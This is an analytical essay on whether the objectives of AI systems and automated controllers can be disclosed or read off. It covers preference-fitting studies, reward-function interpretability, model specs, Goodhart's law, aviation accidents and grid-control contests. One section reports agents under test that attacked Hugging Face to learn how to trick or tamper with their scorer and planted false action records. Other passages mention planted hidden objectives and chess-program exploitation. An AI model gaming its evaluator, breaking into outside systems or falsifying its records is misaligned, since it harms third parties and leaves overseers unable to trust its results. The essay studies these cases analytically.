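The CoinRun agent at least reliably pursued something. It's less clear that a language model does. The loss function scored the model's predictions during training, but it is not part of the program that answers questions. Developers then train the model further on several other objectives, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes the result as a blend that partly conflicts with itself. The model's priorities may also depend on its instructions. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, and that it can play many. Someone could tell the same model to act as a cautious grid engineer and later as an aggressive power trader. On this view, the model may have no single objective function to show its operators.

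Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, present the strongest evidence on the other side. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

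P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ converts the difference into a probability by means of the normal curve. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0.2 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 87% of the time. If no set of averages and spreads fits the choices well, the model doesn't have consistent preferences.

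The fit improved steadily as models got larger. The largest models also preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the triples tested, whereas random answers would produce such a circle a quarter of the time. In the fitted preferences, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny any such preference when asked directly. If they are right, asking a system for its objective isn't a reliable way to find out what it is.

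The basic result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, with questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

Other researchers found much less stability when they changed how they asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys meant to measure which culture's values a model shares. They tested whether results stay the same under different formats, whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. The models did badly on all three. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) points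 out that even swapping the order of the answers or negating a statement makes models less consistent. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites two 2025 findings, that the apparent coherence of a model's values depends strongly on the method of asking and that models' stated preferences differ substantially from those revealed by their choices.

These findings can be reconciled. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) observes that Mazeika and colleagues treat leftover inconsistencies as random variation, which is the kind of variation Khan and colleagues study directly. Suppose a model picks the reserve plant over a blackout 90% of the time with one wording and 30% of the time with another. Fitting both sets of answers together would give a mild preference for the plant, at 60%. But an operator whose software used the second wording would get the blackout 70% of the time.

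Models also do not always act on their rankings of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but too low for an operator to rely on. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the utilities and what the models did.

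A model could also rank outcomes consistently because it has learned from its training text which ones people consider better, without pursuing those outcomes itself. The fitted utilities seem to measure something real about how large models answer questions, but nobody has shown that they work like the *w* in a grid controller. For now, an operator with a language model in her control loop would learn more from testing it with the exact instructions and tools it will have in operation than from its fitted utilities.

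### Reading an objective from the inside

Looking inside the system might avoid the problem of wording. The earliest attempts examined learned reward functions, which are neural networks that imitate a person's judgement and then grade another program during training. A learned reward function is a specified objective that nobody wrote by hand, and it can be wrong before the other program starts learning from it.

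Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, expected learned reward functions to be easier to understand than the behaviour they produce, as a passenger can know that a friend is driving her to the airport without being able to predict the turns. They trained a reward function on a small grid where an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal square. Saliency maps showed that the function responded almost entirely to the picture after each move, although it needed the picture before the move to locate the goal.

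The researchers guessed that the function had learned a different rule: give 0 points if a goal square is visible anywhere, and 1 point otherwise. This rule worked during training because the agent hides the goal square by standing on it. To check their guess, they tested the function on impossible scenes. It gave nearly 1 point when the grid had no goal, and nearly 0 when the grid had two goals and the agent stood on one of them.

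The method recovered the real rule, but an operator who saw only the saliency map couldn't tell whether the error was harmless or disastrous. In a new grid with two goals, the function's outputs were badly wrong, yet an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The researchers point out that the error would matter in a world containing an object that destroys all the goals, because the faulty function would reward the agent for going there.

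Reward shaping can make a reward function look complicated without changing the best policy. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) tried to remove this harmless complexity by having a program search for the shaping term that would make the function as simple as possible. When they had disguised a simple reward by hand, the program recovered something close to the original. It did much less well with rewards learned from examples or from comparisons between pairs of examples. On a grid, these still looked very noisy after the simplification, and an operator couldn't read them. Jenner and Gleave think much of the remaining noise is real error in the learned rewards.

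Researchers can also infer a system's objective in a form that people can read. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) built formulas for the rewards that would explain how simulated robots moved. Each formula had 10 to 20 numbers, compared with 609 in the neural networks that other methods use. For one running robot, the formula's rewards had a correlation of 0.78 with the true ones, which the method had never seen, leaving about 40% of the variation unexplained. A robot trained on the formula for a two-legged walker earned roughly three quarters of the original's true reward. Such a formula could give a rough idea of what a machine is doing, but it would be a poor guide to how the machine would act in an emergency it had not yet faced.

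With language models, researchers have to look for goals that nobody wrote into a separate function. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity. In the largest models, the probes explained the models' choices almost as well as the fitted utilities. This shows that the internal activity contains information about the utilities, but a probe can find information that the model never uses.

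*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a more practical test. The researchers deliberately trained a model to do whatever it believed the reward models in its training would score highly, even when users would dislike the result. Four teams who didn't know this then investigated the model. The three that could examine its parameters and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to it, did not. This is encouraging for regulators and developers who have such access, but most operators are in the fourth team's position. The model also had one definite objective to find, because the researchers had planted it.

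### Objectives in plain language

Developers of language models can't publish a formula for how their models should behave, so some publish descriptions instead. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. Both set out which considerations should usually come first. The Model Spec, for example, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of companies that build on its models, then those of users.

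However, the objective these documents disclose is the specified one, and it is vague. A model that should avoid harm and follow its operator's instructions still has to decide whether saving $40,000 justifies cutting off 20,000 homes, because the documents give no value for *w*.

At least two groups measured in 2025 how well models follow such documents. *SpecEval*, by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, turned more than 100 published statements into test questions for 16 models from six developers, and used the developers' own models as judges. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. The test is fairly lenient, because a model's developer has some influence over both the answers and the judge.

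In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios in which two reasonable principles conflict and gave them to 12 leading models. They found more than 70,000 cases of significant disagreement among the models. Heavy disagreement was a good sign that the specifications were contradictory or ambiguous. Quite often, then, the text left the question open and training settled it in a way that nobody wrote down, so the models weren't always disobeying the text.

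Both studies tested answers to questions. Operators will mostly care about long, multi-step tasks, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cautions that the experiments it cites have not established whether training on written principles works for them.

A published statement is still useful to an operator because she can hold the developer to it. If the statement specifies that the model will ask before disconnecting customers, and the model disconnects them without asking, she can report a fault. Without the statement, she and the developer could argue about whether the model's behavior was a fault.

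### Does strong optimisation always break the link?

Maier and colleagues go further than any of this evidence, arguing that trained systems almost never satisfy their specified objective, that this objective never fully captures what developers want, and that pushing such a system hard enough is likely to turn it against the developers' intentions. If that were true of every controller, disclosing the specified objective would be nearly pointless.

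The first step splits a system's shortfall into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

A trained system is never exactly optimal, since its network may be too small to represent the best solution, its training data may not match the real world, and its training may stop early. These imperfections are little evidence that it has a different goal. A chess program that misses one winning move in a thousand games falls short of its objective, but its goal is still to win. The CoinRun agent did have a different goal, because of its training data. More optimisation on the same levels would not have helped, but moving the coin in a few of them did.

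The second step is more persuasive. Maier and colleagues write the gap between the score and the intention as

ξ = *M* − *G*

where *M* is the score that the system optimises and *G* is what its developers actually want. They rely on mathematical results about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. What happens under strong optimisation seems to depend on whether extreme values are more common in *G* or in ξ. If they are more common in *G*, optimising the score remains useful. As they become more common in ξ, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. Since nobody can write *G* down, nobody can check which case applies, and Maier and colleagues consider the harmful one a plausible default for general-purpose AI.

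The harm a flawed objective can do depends on the limits around the system. Suppose a grid controller can save $10,000 for every hour it runs a transformer above its rating. Its objective leaves out wear, which costs $500 times the square of the number of overloaded hours in a year. Ten such hours save $100,000 and cause $50,000 of damage, so the owner gains $50,000. Thirty hours save $300,000 and cause $450,000 of damage, so the owner loses $150,000 even though the controller's score is higher. If a separate safety device cuts the transformer off after eight overloaded hours, a controller that uses all eight leaves the owner $48,000 better off. The objective still leaves out wear, but the limit keeps the damage smaller than the savings.

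Maier and colleagues say that their mathematical results cover only particular families of probability distributions. They are also writing about general-purpose systems, which have far more ways to go wrong than a transformer controller. Their real examples of such systems include reasoning models that exploited flaws in a chess program's software when they were losing to it. These cases show that there is a gap between the written objective and the intended one, and that capable systems find it, but not that the harm keeps growing.

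*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, reports the most direct experiment on this question. They optimised a language model against a learned reward function, while a second, larger one stood in for what people wanted. The larger function's score rose at first and then fell, as Goodhart's law would suggest. However, the rise and fall followed smooth curves that changed predictably with the size of the first reward function. This gives some reason to doubt Maier and colleagues' claim that the turning point is always impossible to locate in advance, although the experimenters could see it only because they had a stand-in for *G*.

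Disclosure helps with one part of this problem. The transformer's owner can't write down everything she cares about, but an engineer who reads the objective function can notice that it doesn't mention wear. The engineer could not have noticed this from the controller's behaviour until the transformer began to fail. Disclosure doesn't help with the network that has learned never to start the reserve plant, because its documentation contains no error. Somebody has to test that network in a simulated heat wave.

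## Accident reports: how unseen automation goals break the control loop

Aircraft accident investigators have documented for decades how trained operators misjudge their automation. The aircraft systems in the reports discussed here used rules that engineers wrote by hand, not AI. They had no learned objective that could differ from the written one, and the manufacturer could have told every pilot what the automation would do. The accidents can show how much it would have helped the crews to know the automation's goal, but not what happens when a trained network learns the wrong goal.

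### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the accident model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) for accidents in which every part may have worked as designed. Investigators using older methods look for the part that broke, whereas Leveson starts from the limits that keep a system safe, such as the stalling speed an aircraft must stay above, and asks why the people and machines responsible for a limit failed to enforce it. Engineers use a related technique, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to look for hazards before an accident happens.

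In Leveson's account, whoever is in control acts on a "process model", which for a human is a mental model. They update the model with feedback from instruments and use it to choose the next command. If the model is wrong, a competent person can give an unsafe command for sensible reasons. STPA sorts unsafe commands into four types. In the heat wave example, the operator might never start the reserve plant, start it when that would overload a line, start it too late, or shut it down too soon.

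Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They took the simplest arrangement, a person supervising a process that contains an AI system, and listed ways each part of the loop could fail. In one scenario, the person believes the system optimises X, but its reward function is X′, and the tests did not distinguish the two. The operator who misjudged *w* before the heat wave was in this position. In another, the reward function is right but the system learned to pursue Y, like the network that never starts the reserve plant.

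Many of the other scenarios have little to do with objectives. The person may overestimate what the system can do, or fail to notice that conditions have changed since training. She may know that she should intervene but be too slow, or too dependent on the system to switch it off. Disclosing the objective would not help with any of these. Barrett and colleagues call their list incomplete and do not claim that their framework is the best available. They tried it on a hypothetical AI agent that an intelligence agency uses to look for bomb threats in chat messages.

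### Nagoya, 1994: pilot against autopilot

On the night of 26 April 1994, the copilot of China Airlines Flight 140 was flying an Airbus A300 by hand towards Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally activated the go-around lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. The crew still intended to land. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), from Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, begins its account of the causes with this mistake.

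Two surfaces on the tail of an A300 raise and lower the nose. The pilot moves the elevator by pushing or pulling the control column. The horizontal stabiliser is about three times as large and normally moves to take the load off the elevator, which pilots call trimming. If the two surfaces oppose each other for long enough, the stabiliser wins. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes what happened next in *Airbus 300B4-622R*, its account of the accident:

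1. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off at about 1,040 feet, which left it above the path to the runway. The captain noticed that the copilot had triggered the lever, and told him to disengage it and descend.
2. The copilot pushed the column forward. He also engaged the autopilot, which went into go-around mode.
3. The autopilot moved the stabiliser in the nose-up direction, from 5.3 degrees to its limit of about 12.3 degrees. The copilot kept pushing harder, and this hid the effect.
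4. He tried to reduce the force on the column with his trim switch, but the switch does not work while the autopilot is flying.
5. The crew disengaged the autopilot at about 700 feet, but the stabiliser stayed at its limit.
6. As the aircraft slowed, a function that protects against stalling increased the thrust. The engines hang below the wings, so this pushed the nose up further.
7. The captain took over, found that he could not lower the nose, and tried to go around. The aircraft climbed steeply to about 1,700 feet with its nose up to 53 degrees above the horizon, stalled and crashed.

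Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

The copilot wanted to descend but the autopilot's rules called for a climb, so each undid the other's work. Displaying the autopilot's goal as "go-around mode" would have given the captain little new information, because he had already noticed the go-around lever.

The crew seem to have lacked two other pieces of information. The first was what happened when a pilot pushed against the autopilot. In most modes, a force of more than 15 kilograms disconnected it. In land and go-around modes, the pilot overrode the autopilot's control of the elevator, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser. The second was the position of the stabiliser. The indicators were on the console between the pilots, out of view when they looked ahead and hard to read in the dark. The aircraft could sound a warning when the stabiliser moved, but the designers had set it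 to stay silent whenever the autopilot was in command.

Airbus had disclosed the first of these in the operating manual, with a caution that the autopilot would move the stabiliser against a pilot who opposed it, and that this could be hazardous in land and go-around modes. The FAA nevertheless concludes that airlines and crews did not clearly understand these functions. The written caution was evidently poor preparation for a copilot who spent half a minute pushing against the control column.

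An audible warning would have been more useful because it would have alerted the pilots to the movement while there was still time to stop it. Training might have helped too. Pilots could leave go-around mode by selecting any other autopilot mode except land mode, which a crew still hoping to land might well try first.

The pilots might also have survived without understanding the automation any better. In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a software change that, above 400 feet, would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed the controls with more than 15 kilograms of force. The aircraft was well above 400 feet when the struggle began, so the change would probably have given the copilot back control. Airbus recommended the change but no regulator required it, and China Airlines put it off until later maintenance.

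After the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended three changes: training pilots on the hazard, making the autopilot disconnect in every mode when a pilot opposed it, and alerting the crew whenever the stabiliser moved. It did not recommend displaying the autopilot's goal more clearly.

A grid operator could get into a similar struggle. Suppose she expects demand to jump and raises the reserve plant's output by 50 megawatts. The controller detects excess supply and lowers a gas plant's output by 50 megawatts. The total hasn't changed, so she raises the reserve plant's output again. A screen that reads "minimising cost" would be accurate, but she would learn more from one that showed the gas plant's output falling each time she acted.

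### San Francisco, 2013: a speed that nothing was holding

Asiana Airlines Flight 214 hit a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 307 people on board died. A captain new to the Boeing 777 was flying, with an instructor supervising him and a third pilot watching from behind. The pilots believed that the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, was maintaining their speed.

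The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* reports that the aircraft was too high and that the trainee chose an autopilot mode called flight level change to bring it down faster. In this mode the autopilot flies the aircraft to the altitude the pilots have selected. Less than a minute earlier the trainee had selected 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, and he had apparently forgotten. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.

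At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the correct approach speed. But its engines were still idling, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the 700 or so needed to stay on the right path. According to the NTSB's slides *Operational Factors*, by the time the instructor called out "speed" and added power, the aircraft was at 90 feet and 110 knots and could no longer climb away.

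The display had shown the active mode. William Bramble, one of the investigators, later said at a Flight Safety Foundation conference that the display had announced the mode change for 10 seconds and none of the three pilots noticed. The instructor was busy with the flaps when the trainee selected flight level change, and the trainee did not call out his selection, although the airline's procedures required it.

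This suggests that displaying a controller's current goal may not solve the problem. Part of the trouble may be the word HOLD, which means that the autothrottle leaves the thrust levers where the pilot puts them. A tired pilot could easily think it means that the automation is holding the speed. "Autothrottle not controlling speed" would have been much clearer. Even so, three people who missed HOLD for 10 seconds could have missed a clearer message too, and dedicated displays had no detectable benefit for the nuclear crews either.

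The NTSB's full report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), concludes that the trainee switched off automatic speed control because of a "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic." He also thought the autothrottle would engage automatically if the aircraft became too slow, but that feature did not work in HOLD mode. According to the pilots' association AOPA, he told investigators after the crash that he was "astonished" at how much speed the system had let the aircraft lose.

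Yet a ground instructor at Asiana told the NTSB that this pilot was among the students he had warned about the exception. The warning may have been too brief, or the pilot may have forgotten it under pressure. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots needed about three months of regular flights with an autoflight system before they felt comfortable with their understanding of it. If that is typical, telling operators about a mode once in a classroom is probably not enough.

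The NTSB found that Boeing's 777 manuals also didn't mention that the autothrottle goes back to maintaining speed when the autopilot and both pilots' flight directors (displays that guide the pilot's steering) are off. On the approach, the Asiana crew switched off one flight director, then turned it back on before switching off the other. If both had been off at once, the autothrottle would have maintained 137 knots. NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt complained that pilots could work out the autothrottle's behaviour only by piecing the documentation together. Better documents might have prevented the trainee's original mistake, though probably not the crew's failure to notice it.

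The crew could have understood a speed alert without understanding the modes. The aircraft had such an alert, but Boeing had designed it for cruising flight, where the crew has plenty of height to recover. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA called for requirements for low-energy alerts suited to each situation. It also called for better 777 training and documentation, and a review of how the aircraft controls its speed.

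The crew also had little time and used it badly. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the trainee took at least 24. Each believed the other was responsible for abandoning the landing, possibly because the airline's policies were inconsistent. Asiana's rules required a steady approach by 500 feet, and this one clearly wasn't steady. If either pilot had abandoned the landing then, nobody would have needed to know what the autothrottle was doing.

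### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: a function the pilots had not heard of

On 29 October 2018, the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 were struggling with software missing from their manuals. Boeing had given the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles to the airflow. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose when a sensor showed too steep an angle. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on one sensor at a time.

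On Flight 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), MCAS lowered the nose, the captain raised it with his trim switch, and a few seconds later MCAS lowered it again. After more than 20 rounds of this, he handed the controls to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The committee listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training among the factors that contributed to the crash.

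Of the three failures, this one most strongly supports disclosure. A pilot who had known that a single faulty sensor could make the aircraft lower its nose repeatedly would have had a reason to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and would not have expected each correction to end the problem.

Another crew, who had also been unable to read about MCAS, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They used the cutout switches to turn off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, then flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. They had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves when it shouldn't, and a third pilot in the cockpit. So a crew could survive without knowing what MCAS was for or even that it existed. But their maintenance log entry didn't mention that they had used the cutout switches, which might have been the most useful thing for the next crew to know.

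In early November 2018, Boeing and the FAA warned airlines that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements, and told pilots to stop them with the cutout switches. A few days later, Boeing named and explained MCAS in a separate message.

Four months after these warnings, on 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced the same failure soon after leaving Addis Ababa. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, MCAS moved the stabiliser twice before the pilots followed the warnings' advice and used the cutout switches. The stabiliser was still in a nose-down position. The engines had stayed near take-off power, so the aircraft was flying very fast, and the first officer reported that trimming by hand wasn't working. The recorded data suggest that the pilots then switched the electric motor back on. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more, and the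 aircraft dived about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagreed about how much of this to attribute to the crew. The NTSB accepted that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to the crew's actions and that the pilots could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. Even if the NTSB is right, the warning did not prepare this crew well enough to save the aircraft. It identified the right switch, but the pilots also had to reduce power early and correct the trim before using it, while a stall warning shook the control column and their instruments showed conflicting readings.

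In September 2019, the NTSB reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and respond correctly. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. Somebody who reads a function's purpose can make the same mistake, because the purpose doesn't show what the cockpit will be like when the function goes wrong.

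The FAA may have needed to know about MCAS even more than the pilots did. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had too little awareness of MCAS to assess it independently. With that knowledge, an FAA engineer could have asked why one sensor was enough, months before any passenger flew. The pilots had only minutes to respond and could not change the design.

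When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required the manuals to describe MCAS and pilots to practise handling its failures in a simulator. It also required changes to the software, which now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the column. Of these changes, only the description in the manuals is disclosure. The software limits would protect even a crew that had forgotten that description.

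### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports cover only flights that went wrong. Suppose that pilots misread a mode on 1,000 landings, notice in time on 998 of them, and crash on the other two. Investigators write reports on the two crashes, and a reader of those reports might conclude that misreading a mode usually ends in a crash, although it did so in 0.2% of cases. There is also no count of the flights on which a hidden function worked so well that the pilots never needed to know about it.

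The bias can also make disclosure look better than it is. If a crew lets its speed fall because everyone is reading a new display about the automation, investigators might record poor monitoring and never consider that the display distracted the crew. Investigators also already know which of dozens of indications mattered, so an unread mode label can look much more important to them than it did in the cockpit.

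Near misses correct for some of this. In 1985, the crew of another A300 pushed against the autopilot and drove the stabiliser to its nose-up limit, as the copilot did at Nagoya nine years later. The nose rose to 24 degrees, but an autopilot mode change then let the stabiliser move back, and they recovered. They had been near 4,200 feet when the trouble began, about four times as high as the crew at Nagoya. There is no sign that they understood the autopilot any better. The extra height gave them time, and the mode change stopped the autopilot from counteracting their inputs. Comparing two flights can't show how much each of these mattered, but it gives some reason to doubt that knowledge of the autopilot's goal decided the outcome.

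The same comparison suggests that designers should ask what an operator can still do once she understands the problem. A grid operator who reads that *w* is $1,000 and disagrees with it needs a way to start the reserve plant, enough time for the plant to warm up, and a controller that will not reduce output elsewhere to cancel her decision.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, 2026

A more recent incident did involve AI, and the hard part was establishing what objective the agents had learned. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let an outside team of three study the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’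 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent attacks practice software and hands in a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Many had been given impossible tasks by accident. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face.

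The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported at the time that OpenAI first said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded instead that the attack seemed mainly aimed at "understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys". It found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. They were reluctant to use these flags because they believed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues about the scorer in other groups' runs of the test, which were stored at Hugging Face.

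The agents feared a check that OpenAI had not switched on. They misunderstood the function that scored them, much as the Asiana crew misunderstood the autothrottle. If the agents had known the real scoring rule, they might have handed in their flags and left Hugging Face alone. But they would then simply have been gaming the scorer, and their passing scores would have meant nothing. A test with impossible tasks and an exploitable scorer would not have worked properly whether or not OpenAI disclosed the scoring rule.

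METR reconstructed the motive from what the agents had written. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chain of thought, the text in which such models reason before acting, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some wanted solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted access or tools that the group could share. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

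A written reason isn't necessarily the real cause of an action, for a machine or a person, but in this case other evidence supports it. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so an answer key would have been little use to them. They also spent days on other ways to fool the scorer before turning to Hugging Face, which fits METR's account better than the first account.

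The evidence has gaps, though. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI models they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had planted false records of their actions while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, and the agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, but METR could not rule out better-hidden falsifications. It also could not question the main model involved.

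Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had set the dates and questions for *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* and could remove material from the report. One asked for the kind of access the NTSB has after a crash. METR had already answered part of this by stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigation did not cover how the agents came to behave this way in training, so the report establishes a probable motive but not its origin.

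The investigation covered only agents that had used the message board, which also biased its sample toward failures. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and we can't tell from the report how the rest would have behaved if they had found the board.

For an operator, the important difference from the aircraft is that the useful information was in the agents' messages and chains of thought, which showed that they intended to attack another company to find out how their work was scored. OpenAI ran the scorer and could read its code at any time. Someone who read it carefully might have predicted that agents would cheat, but hardly that hundreds of them would carry out such an attack. More than two days passed between the first message on the board and the start of the attack, compared with about half a minute for the copilot at Nagoya. An operator who had been reading those messages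 and had the authority to stop the test would have had plenty of time to do so.

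## Infrastructure controllers in use: what their operators can see

Few of the systems that run infrastructure today resemble the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In power grids, most software that acts automatically follows fixed rules or solves an optimisation problem that engineers specified, so operators could in principle read its objective. Learning systems mostly give advice or run in simulators, with cooling plants the main exception.

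### Who acts and who advises

RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid, still relies on engineers to reroute power. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) reports that these engineers mostly look for solutions by hand, check them in a simulation tool, and depend heavily on experience. Some equipment acts alone but does not learn, such as the protective devices that disconnect overloaded lines and the optimisers that set the output of power stations every five minutes in many electricity markets.

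Researchers have tried to build AI controllers for power grids. In *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), Marot, Donnot and colleagues expected that no grid company would deploy a fully autonomous one any time soon, because the reliability requirements are so high. More recent work gives little reason to think this has changed. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) still describes reinforcement learning as something that could assist operators. A July 2026 survey, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, finds a gap between benchmark tests and operational needs in power systems and three other fields, along with inadequate human oversight.

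*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission control room. It suggests actions, and the operator decides whether to take them. Railway automation is at a similar stage. The Swiss Federal Railways' control system monitors trains and offers alternative routes, and Germany's Deutsche Bahn has an automatic dispatching assistant. But researchers test the more ambitious learning systems in a simulator, Flatland. In air traffic control, people remain responsible for safety at every stage, from planning months ahead to directing aircraft in flight.

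Water companies automate more of the routine work. Several Dutch utilities use software that forecasts demand and sets the flow out of the treatment plant, while keeping reservoirs between a minimum and maximum level. The forecast adapts to new data, but engineers wrote the objective, and an operator can check the reservoir levels on a screen.

### The score in the grid contests

The best-documented objectives for grid controllers that learn come from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests that RTE started in 2019. Entrants submit a program that runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The simulator is essential because these programs learn by trial and error, and *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains that they can't do that on a real grid.

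The first contest rewarded spare capacity on the lines. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, define it for each line and then add up the results:

margin = max(0, 1 − current / limit)

score = Σ [1 − (1 − margin)²]

Because the score squares each line's load, it rewards relieving nearly full lines the most. Cutting a line's load from 90% of its limit to 80% raises the score by 0.17, while cutting it from 20% to 10% raises the score by only 0.03. A controller can therefore raise its score by taking 10 points off a nearly full line, even if that adds 10 points to each of as many as five nearly empty ones. An illegal action scored zero for that step, and a cascading failure scored zero for the whole scenario.

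Later contests replaced spare capacity with money. The version in Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, has three parts:

cost = energy losses + operation + blackout

The first part of the score is the electricity that the lines lose as heat, multiplied by the market price. The second is the cost of changing the output of power stations or using batteries. Rerouting power through switches costs almost nothing, so it scores better than either. The third part applies only if the grid fails before the scenario ends, and equals all the electricity still to be supplied, multiplied by the market price.

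The organisers converted these costs to a scale from −100 to 100, with 0 for a controller that does nothing. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2020 contest, completing a scenario by keeping the grid running earned 80 points, and reducing operating costs by a further 20% earned the last 20. The best entries in the two parts of that contest averaged 59.26 and 51.06.

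*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the contest's operating cost, which also has a parameter α for trading off two smaller costs, energy losses and payments to power stations. It sets α to 1, so a dollar of either counts the same.

Serré and colleagues expect the blackout term to be so large that a controller that completes a scenario always beats one that doesn't. The term's size depends on how long the outage lasts in the simulation, not on any judgement about how much a blackout hurts people. On a grid with an average demand of 3,000 MW and a price of €50 per megawatt-hour, a blackout with 100 hours left in the scenario costs €15 million, and one with an hour left costs €150,000. Real customers would be just as upset by either. An operator who read only "cost of blackout" in the documentation would not learn that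 the cost depends on the time left.

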